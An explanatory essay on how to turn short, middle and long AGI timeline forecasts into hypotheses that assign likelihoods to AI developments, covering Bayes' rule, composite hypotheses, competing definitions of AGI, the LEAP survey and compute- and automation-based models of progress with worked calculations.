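# Turning short and long AI timelines into hypotheses that give AI developments a likelihood

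## What a likelihood ratio needs from a timeline hypothesis

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Some forecasters expect AGI before the end of 2030, others after 2040, and some doubt it will ever come.

People who follow the field often treat a strong new AI model as a reason to shorten their timelines and a weak one as a reason to lengthen them. The likelihood ratio measures how strong such a reason is. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, so a ratio of one means that the observation favors neither. For timelines, these two probabilities are hard to get because a forecast like "AGI by 2030" does not include a probability for anything a model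 might do in 2026.

Three hypotheses cover the possible dates for AGI. The short hypothesis is that it arrives by the end of 2030, the middle that it arrives from 2031 through 2040, and the long that it arrives after 2040 or never.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects a likelihood ratio to a change of belief. Yudkowsky (2016) explains it with a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 3:1. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives odds of 3:4, or a probability of about 43% that a patient with a positive result is sick. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients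 who test positive, or about 43%, are sick.

In general:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

Here H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, E is the observation, and the bar means "if the following is true". The proof starts from P(H) times P(E|H), which is the probability that the hypothesis and the observation are both true. Dividing that by P(E) gives P(H|E). P(E) is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels when we divide P(H₁|E) by P(H₂|E).

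Statisticians call P(E|H) the likelihood, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls unfortunate but now unavoidable. In ordinary speech, "the likelihood of AGI by 2030" means the probability that AGI arrives by then, but in the technical sense it means the probability of some observation if AGI does arrive by then.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so a test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would be equally good evidence when positive. With the original test, 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones get a negative result, so the ratio for a negative is 1:7 and the odds of sickness fall to 1:28. Likewise, a forecaster who has likelihoods for a strong AI release can work out in advance how much a weak one should shift the odds.

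The rule works for any two rival hypotheses, even if they don't cover every possibility. The short and long hypotheses leave out the years from 2031 to 2040. A likelihood ratio of 3 for short over long triples the odds of short against long, but the middle hypothesis may still have become more probable relative to both.

Likelihoods are appealing largely because people who disagree about a hypothesis can still agree on how probable it makes an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three circumstances in which they can agree: the hypothesis implies an objective probability for the observation, the hypothesis logically entails it, or people know how often such observations occur when the hypothesis is true. The clinic meets the third condition because it can count sick patients, but there are no past cases of AGI arriving by 2030 in which to count how often a given development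 occurs.

### Simple and composite hypotheses

Statisticians distinguish hypotheses that fix a likelihood from those that don't. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) treat a hypothesis as a collection of probability distributions and call it simple when the collection holds just one. "This coin lands heads 60% of the time" is simple, and it gives seven heads in ten tosses a probability of about 21%. "This coin favours heads" is composite because it includes every bias from just over one half up to certainty, and the probability of seven heads depends on the bias.

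A small clinical trial shows what goes wrong. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, takes it from the statistician Richard Royall: 17 patients received a new treatment, nine of them improved, and the researchers wanted to know whether the true success rate was above 0.2, the rate they assumed for the standard treatment. "Above 0.2" is composite. The standard formula for counting successes gives these likelihoods for four particular rates:

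| True success rate | Probability of exactly 9 successes in 17 | Ratio to a rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 0.00009 | 1/22 |

The last three rates all belong to the hypothesis "above 0.2". Two of them make the result far more probable than a rate of 0.2 does, and the third makes it far less probable. Royall advised researchers only to compare chosen pairs of rates, because the law of likelihood (the principle that an observation supports whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability) covers only simple hypotheses. Zhang objects that the choice of pairs is rather subjective, and that even many comparisons may not answer the researchers' question.

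A composite hypothesis, such as "the treatment beats 0.2", has a likelihood only once somebody has weighted its parts, and the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose that, if the treatment beats 0.2, its rate is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average of the two likelihoods is then about 0.093, and the likelihood ratio against a rate of 0.2 is 44. If 0.9 gets nine tenths of the weight instead, the ratio drops to 9, although the patients and their results have not changed.

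### What a bare date leaves open

"AGI by 2030" is composite in the same way, but is harder to handle because nobody has listed its parts. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in 2026 that scores at least 70% on some hard benchmark. If AGI arrives by 2030 through steady progress, such a score is about what one would expect, with a probability of, say, 0.6. If today's methods disappoint until a breakthrough in 2028 leads quickly to AGI, the probability is perhaps 0.1. The long hypothesis is composite too. Benchmark scores may climb fast while AI stays poor at the messy parts of real jobs, in which case the probability of such a score is again 0.6, or progress may have stalled already, in which case it is 0.05.

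These figures are invented, but they show how much the likelihood ratio between "AGI by 2030" and "AGI after 2040" can vary. It is 12, 2, 1 or one sixth, depending on which short world is compared with which long world.

A date fixes the probability of a few observations. If the short hypothesis is true, some system will pass the AGI test by the end of 2030, so reaching January 2031 without one would refute it. This reasoning is little help in estimating how likely a particular 2026 release would be under the hypothesis.

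A timeline hypothesis gives AI developments a likelihood only when combined with further claims about how AI gets from here to AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls such claims auxiliary hypotheses. In its example, a blood count bears on whether a patient has a certain disorder only in light of claims about what the disorder does to blood. Similarly, to use a benchmark score as evidence about the date of AGI, a forecaster needs claims about which scores come before AGI, and by how many years. Psychologists have a milder version of this problem, since they may need to add only the size of an effect. A theory that some training improves memory, for example, may not specify by how much. Dienes (2019) argues in *How Do I Know What My Theory Predicts?* that getting evidence for or against a theory, relative to the hypothesis of no effect, requires knowing what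 the theory predicts, and offers rules of thumb for choosing the effect size.

### Working backwards from one's own update

A likelihood ratio should come from how probable each timeline hypothesis made a development, because the ratio is meant to justify the change in odds. Suppose a forecaster works backwards instead. They hold odds of 1:2 for short over long timelines. After a laboratory releases a model that impresses them, the odds feel more like 1:1. They divide the new odds by the old and report that the release had a likelihood ratio of 2, but this number only measures how much their odds moved.

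Bayes' rule makes the likelihood ratio equal to the new odds divided by the old odds, so a consistent forecaster whose odds moved from 1:2 to 1:1 must have treated the release as twice as probable under the short hypothesis as under the long one. But a ratio of 2 calculated from those odds only restates the update, so the argument is circular if the forecaster then offers the ratio as the reason for the update. Had the new odds felt like 2:1, the same division would have given 4, and nothing in the calculation could have shown that 4 was too high.

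There is something to be said for gut reactions all the same. An experienced researcher may know things that are hard to put into words, and other people can sensibly treat the reaction as expert testimony. It remains testimony about a conclusion, though, and turning it into a ratio gives those who reacted differently nothing to check. (Deriving a ratio from conditional forecasts that people made before the release is a different exercise, because nobody had yet reacted to it.)

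Updating by feel can also count the same evidence more than once. In the LessWrong forum post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, Max H (2024) warns that people remember a series of gut checks that all pointed the same way and end up with one enormous update, without noticing that they made the same gut check each time. In the post's example, someone's theory of AI might have given a low probability to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and that should count against the theory. But once such a model exists and one method of steering its behaviour works, most theories would give the next method a high probability of working too, so each new paper on steering is not new evidence against the theory. Explicit likelihoods make the mistake visible, because one has to ask how probable the second observation was given the first.

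One way to avoid this circularity is to use a model of progress, meaning an account of what drives AI capability that predicts both arrival dates and nearer observations. A deliberately crude model might assume that benchmark scores rise with the computing power that companies use for training, and that AGI arrives when this computing power passes some threshold. Given a growth rate and a threshold, with some uncertainty about each, the model produces a range of scores for 2026 and a range of years for AGI. The scores supply the likelihood, which therefore doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the release. The years show which timeline hypothesis the model belongs under.

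That protection is only partial, because someone who has already seen the score can pick a model to fit it. Max H accepts that theories that only explain the past can suffer from overfitting and hindsight bias, but thinks this often isn't an issue for models of AI development, since people generally can't agree even on a description of past events. That seems too relaxed for a single published benchmark score, because everyone can agree on the number, so it is easy to fit a model to it. It is safer to write the model down before the release or, if that isn't possible, to set its inputs from older data.

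### Reasoning inside each hypothesis

Most of Max H's post is about what a person must be able to do before a likelihood means anything. Mainly, they must be able to "mentally inhabit" each hypothesis, including those that seem quite unlikely. This means supposing the hypothesis is true and understanding how it works in enough detail to infer what else would be true, test it against imaginary observations, and see how their beliefs would change inside that world.

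Imagining a world in which AGI arrives in 2029 is harder than textbook examples of likelihood ratios suggest. In those examples, a world in which a certain patient is sick looks almost exactly like ours, so it is easy to imagine what a test would show. Max H compares the task with the Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it, and thinks that reasoning from within another person's model of AI development is probably harder. Even the people who first proposed the main competing models often cannot do this for their rivals' models.

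When people assign likelihoods to timeline hypotheses, the most likely mistake is to caricature the one they doubt. Many people with long timelines expect good AI releases but think something else will take decades, so a high score in 2026 may not surprise them. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may instead picture the long hypothesis as a world in which AI does badly, and then every good release seems to count heavily against it. The opposite mistake is to find the short hypothesis absurd and therefore give it a low likelihood whatever happens. This confuses the probability of the hypothesis with the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and it counts the same doubt twice, in the prior odds and again in the likelihood ratio.

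According to the post, one also needs at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence. Detectives in a murder mystery cannot say how probable a clue is if a given suspect did it until they have some idea how anyone could have done it, so such stories often depend on finding the weapon or the time of death. Max H considers explicit updating premature without such a hypothesis. The post argues from examples and tests none of its advice, and one reader replied that its two requirements are just what clear thinking about anything requires. That may be so, but "AGI by 2030" does not meet them as it stands.

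It is harder to assign a likelihood under the long hypothesis, because "after 2040 or never" is close to "none of the above". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can almost never calculate how likely an observation would be if every hypothesis anyone has formulated were false. So someone has to write down specific ways AGI could fail to arrive by 2040, and leave a share of the probability, the catch-all, for ways nobody has thought of.

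The likelihoods don't have to be exact, since bounds on them can be enough. If a release has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 under the short hypothesis and between 0.2 and 0.3 under the long one, the ratio of short to long lies between 1 and 3, so the release cannot be evidence for long timelines over short ones.

Turning a timeline forecast into a likelihood ratio takes five steps. First, the forecaster decides what event counts as AGI and which dates separate the hypotheses. Second, they choose models of progress that could make each hypothesis true. Third, they give each model a weight, which is its probability if the hypothesis containing it is true. Fourth, they describe the AI release precisely enough that a model could have assigned it a probability beforehand. Fifth, they take the weighted average of the models' likelihoods within each hypothesis and divide one average by the other.

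## Fixing the event and the dates

Suppose that by 2029 a leading AI company would rather fire all its programmers than stop using AI to write code, but no AI can yet do all of an accountant's or a lawyer's work. The short hypothesis is true in that world if AGI means automated programming, but if AGI means matching professionals in every office job, it has not arrived and may be decades away. Two forecasters who agree about everything in this world could therefore still put it under different hypotheses. They could then compute different likelihood ratios from the same release, because the likelihood of a composite hypothesis is an average over the worlds it contains.

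Forecast dates also depend on the test. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. A prediction without a precise test is hard to score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely so that the prediction can be scored, and puts the chance of it coming true under that definition at about 6%.

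### Four tests for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's test for AGI. The system must be on sale, and it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

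In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues asked when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The median estimates were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and 40 years for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Those medians correspond to about 2027, 2036 and 2063, so one falls in each of the three date ranges.

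The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its charts, the group uses "AGI" for a different milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

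*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, uses "Exceptional AGI", a level from an earlier classification of AI systems. The paper describes this as a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It uses "short timelines" to mean that such a system arrives before the end of the current decade.

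| Test | Standard the AI must reach | Range of work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than 5 times human cost |
| Remote jobs | Good enough to replace the worker | 99% of jobs that were fully remote in 2023 | None stated |
| Automated Coder | More valuable to the company than its engineers | Software engineering at the leading AI company | None stated |
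| Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile of skilled adults | "A wide range" of non-physical tasks | None stated |

Apart from the Automated Coder, which is the narrowest, these tests can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. An AI at the 95th percentile in every occupation could pass the LEAP test without being an Exceptional AGI, while one at the 99th percentile in most fields but incompetent in one occupation could be an Exceptional AGI and fail the LEAP test. The LEAP test also lets an AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If those tasks are essential, an AI could pass without being able to replace anyone in the sense of the 2023 dialogue.

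Different tests are easy to confuse. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post summarizes the LEAP test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Shah and colleagues say that the forecasts they collect use different thresholds, but their best example of support for short timelines is a crowd forecast giving an 80% chance that AI will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. To pass, an AI must convince at least two of three judges, in two-hour interviews, that it is human. A system might do that and still fall well short of the 99th percentile at skilled work.

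### Releases that bear on one test more than another

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, bears most directly on the Automated Coder. The research organization METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, compared with about five hours for the version released ten weeks earlier.

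*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80%-success time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. This change and faster growth in measured time horizons moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group's medians for TED-AI also moved forward by about a year and a half. This fits its model, in which AI that automates coding then speeds up the rest of AI research. A forecaster who doubts this connection could treat Opus 4.6 as strong evidence about the Automated Coder but very weak evidence about when AI will match accountants.

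Prices matter most under the LEAP test. A company might sell an AI that does professional work well but costs twenty times as much as the people it would replace, and then release a version that does the same work at four times their cost. The new version could be the first to pass the LEAP test, but it would not change the date of Exceptional AGI, because that definition has no cost limit.

Other releases, such as a model that picks up an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, would bear mainly on Exceptional AGI, whose definition includes learning new skills. Such a model might matter little for the Automated Coder if companies can already train their models on huge amounts of code. A better warehouse robot would hardly bear on any of the four tests, but it would matter for the surveys Shah and colleagues cite, in which AI researchers estimate when machines will do every task better and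 more cheaply than human workers.

### The LEAP forecast

In its eighth LEAP survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked indirectly when AGI will exist. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If the panelists do agree, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

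The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100, so the probabilities by year need multiplying by 0.8:

P(agreement by 2039) ≈ 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

P(agreement by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

P(agreement by 2065) ≈ 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The overall probability reaches one half only in about 2057, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Extending the first line to the end of 2040 on the same assumption gives about 22%, leaving about 78% for the long hypothesis.

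These results are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, probabilities of 10%, 60% and 25% for 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall probabilities for 2039 are 9%, 48% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. If the same second answers had come in the order 25%, 10% and 60%, the median would have been 22.5%. An exact figure requires multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

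The experts' LEAP dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so. This is only weak evidence that the LEAP dates are too late, because people can underestimate the next two years of progress and still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades.

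Differences between tests do not explain all the disagreement about dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). TED-AI has to match top experts, a higher standard of skill than LEAP's 90th percentile, yet they expect it far sooner than the LEAP experts expect their panel to recognize AGI. The assumption about slowdowns and the extra six months of evidence may account for some of the gap, but most of it is probably a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

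### Asking what a panel will say

A panel vote gives the question a definite answer even if people argue about whether AGI exists. But the panel could agree too early, too late or wrongly, so the probability of a vote is not quite the probability of AGI.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over this. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of that year, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of votes. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

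The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through how far apart the numbers can be. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. This expert thinks most panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that a minority would choose it even if it didn't. The survey scored answers by their squared error, which rewards predicting the average share, and in titotal's example that average is 35%. Asking for the probability that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" would not fix the problem either. If the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, the answer should be:

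0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If they did, it is unclear what the 23% measures.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the panel vote because researchers can later check a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can provide useful information by predicting what the others will say. titotal agrees that questions researchers can score are valuable, but wants the survey to ask for the panelists' own beliefs as well. Someone who gives the panel a 50% chance of choosing "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or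 may think that the panel chooses at random.

The AGI question in the eighth survey avoids the first mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answers are still beliefs about a vote. It is also harder to defend this question on the grounds that researchers can check the answers, since the institute announced LEAP as a three-year project and the median year is 2050. For the likelihood ratio, it is better to define the short and long hypotheses by when an AI first passes the test and to treat the panel's forecast as an imperfect estimate of that date.

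### Where the date ranges begin and end

Calendar years are safer than the words "short" and "long", whose meanings have changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) cites Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, a forecast now common among people known for long timelines.

"By 2030" is still ambiguous. Shah and colleagues define short timelines as ending with the current decade, which most readers would take to mean the end of 2029, but they write in their abstract that powerful AI could plausibly arrive "by 2030". As of December 2026, including 2030 extends the remaining window from three years to four. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, which implies roughly even odds that it arrives by the end of 2029 and clearly better odds that it arrives by the end of 2030. The short hypothesis includes all of 2030.

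Hypotheses about when AGI will arrive also need different labels from people's timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* divides survey respondents at 2030 but describes Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031, as having short timelines. That label is reasonable for a person, since someone with that median gives nearly even odds to AGI by the end of 2030, but the short hypothesis is false if AGI arrives in 2031.

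The long hypothesis has to include the possibility that the event never happens. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100, which is about a quarter of the 78% estimated above for the long hypothesis. Without that part, the hypothesis would leave out worlds in which AI research hits an obstacle it cannot overcome, and a strong release in 2026 may be less likely in those worlds than in worlds where AGI arrives in 2045.

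Another choice is whether the date refers to capability or deployment. In the 2023 dialogue, the question was when AI *could* replace remote workers, which may be years before employers do so. The LEAP test is slightly closer to deployment because it requires the system to be on sale. Ord is more interested in effects, because people want their plans to produce results before AI transforms the world. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

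For judging AI releases, it is better to date the event by capability than by deployment. If the date referred to deployment, a law that kept AI out of hospitals could make the long hypothesis true without any change in what AI can do. The drawback of using capability is that a company may keep its best model to itself. If a model passes every other part of the LEAP test in a laboratory in late 2030 but goes on sale in 2031, the short hypothesis is true on a pure capability test and false on LEAP's. A forecaster who adopts the LEAP test to use its published forecasts has to keep the sale requirement and count the event from the date of sale.

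The years from 2031 through 2040 need their own hypothesis because a good deal of the probability lies there. Cotra's 2023 median falls in that decade, as does Ord's median of 2038. Adding those years to the long hypothesis would group a world where AGI arrives in January 2031 with worlds where it never arrives. The January 2031 world's AI releases in 2026 would probably look much more like those of a world where AGI arrives in December 2030. Leaving those years out would give a forecaster the odds of short against long timelines, but not the probability of either.

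### Ord's objection to "short versus long"

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than ask whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must think some equally capable people are very unlikely to be right. The experts' own forecasts are also broad. Ord cites a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The most likely year is 2028 and the median is 2030, but the forecast leaves a 10% chance for dates more than about 25 years away. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100.

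On this view, some of the positions in the public argument are compatible. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, another that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and Ord believes both. Ord also dislikes how people join a camp and celebrate whenever the latest evidence favors it.

This is a good argument against believing firmly in either date range, but the two can be compared without firm belief in either. A medical test has the same likelihood ratio however likely the patient is to be sick. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years and an even chance of arriving by 2038, which puts the short hypothesis at a little under 20% and the long one at a little under 50%. When a new model comes out, someone with these beliefs still needs to know how probable the release was under each hypothesis to tell how much of the forecast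 should move toward earlier or later years.

Ord's worry about vagueness is harder to answer. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once inside they can't agree on when they entered it. He mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but he thinks the matter is open to debate. If the article's standard is right, the short hypothesis is already true and no further release can be evidence for or against it. A numerical test like LEAP's reduces this problem, but people would still have to agree on which tasks count and who is at the 90th percentile.

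## Models of progress and what each predicts

After choosing a test for AGI and the date ranges, a forecaster needs models of progress. Each model has inputs, such as computing power or staff, and a mechanism that turns them into AI capability. Four kinds of observation are especially useful for telling the models apart: benchmark scores, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work), AI companies' revenue, and everyday reliability (how often AI does ordinary work correctly without anyone checking it).

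*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, sorts experts into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" think that today's methods, with more computing power and AI's help in research, could produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas. "Economic skeptics" doubt that capable AI will change the economy quickly. Two other possibilities bring the number of models to five. AI companies may run short of chips, power or money, and governments or companies may slow AI down on purpose.

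### Trend growth plus automated research

The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates past growth in computing power and research staff and adds a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up coding and research, bringing the next AI sooner. The group combines training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, so training a model twice as efficiently counts the same as training it on twice as many chips. In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold.

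Nobody can observe that threshold, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated it separately from METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which they trust most. With time horizons, it is unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite length would.

Their simplest version needs only three numbers and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. (An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is whatever exceeds one.) The wait for the Automated Coder is then:

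months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the threshold − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

August 2026 + 21 months = May 2028

The same assumptions give predictions that people can check earlier. Uplift should reach 3 by mid-January 2027, 5 by mid-June and 9 by mid-November.

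All three inputs are open to dispute. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own figures too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project's full model puts the threshold at 32 rather than 20. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows:

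| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |

Even if AI was hardly helping programmers in August 2026, the Automated Coder still arrives before the end of 2030, because a lower starting point adds only a few doublings. The doubling time matters more. With Kokotajlo's other two figures, it would have to exceed 12 months to delay the Automated Coder past 2030, and 40 months to delay it past 2040. So someone who accepts this mechanism but expects no Automated Coder before 2041 must think that uplift takes about eight times as long to double as Kokotajlo estimates.

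The overall forecasts in August, which combine the full model with each forecaster's own adjustments, covered a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance of a date after April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029, with a 10% chance of a date after January 2050. Lifland's forecast had a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. One model with uncertain inputs can therefore produce scenarios that fit the short, middle and long hypotheses.

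METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon provided evidence that progress was outpacing these forecasts. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a METR team investigated for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, the chance of a multiplier that high in November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three.

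That 4% is a likelihood because the model implied it before anyone saw METR's result. Even a model with early dates can give very fast progress a low probability. This alone does not count against the short hypothesis, since models with later dates probably gave the same acceleration an even lower probability.

The group then kept only the simulated histories in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it favored histories in which AI's contribution was growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027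 if nobody deliberately slows things down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

- Effective compute grows through both better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
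- Better software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's very rough estimate to ten times the labor.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Kokotajlo's August medians imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by early November, although speeding up coding differs from speeding up research as a whole.

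Reports from staff are the weakest part of this model. METR (2026) criticized the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a survey of model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

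Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but point out that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right and the Automated Coder arrives one doubling later. The exaggeration would have to grow over time to produce a false trend. METR's November assessment used benchmark results as well as surveys. However, Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

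The model predicts that benchmark scores will rise at an increasing rate as AI research is automated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was rising by about 15 points a year in August. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, though Lifland and colleagues think revenue growth will soon slow and use fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. AI also has to become more reliable, at least in programming, because a company can't do without its engineers if they still have to check the code.

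### Growth that runs short of inputs

The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and this cannot go on for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026, computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 40% more of it each year, the largest run will cost about $160 billion in 2030 and more than $2 trillion in 2032. Growth will slow when companies run out of money, electricity or chips. Data may run short too. One estimate in the RAND review is that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the good public text written by humans.

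In this model, AI progress is fast until roughly 2030 and slow afterwards, which has an odd effect on the dates. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. Suppose the answer lies somewhere within the next 12 powers of ten, with the same probability for each. Growth of fivefold a year covers 2.8 powers of ten from 2027 through 2030. If spending then stops growing, so that computing power rises only because chips get cheaper, the next ten years cover just 1.5 more:

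P(short) = 2.8 / 12 ≈ 23%

P(middle) = 1.5 / 12 ≈ 12%

P(long) ≈ 65%

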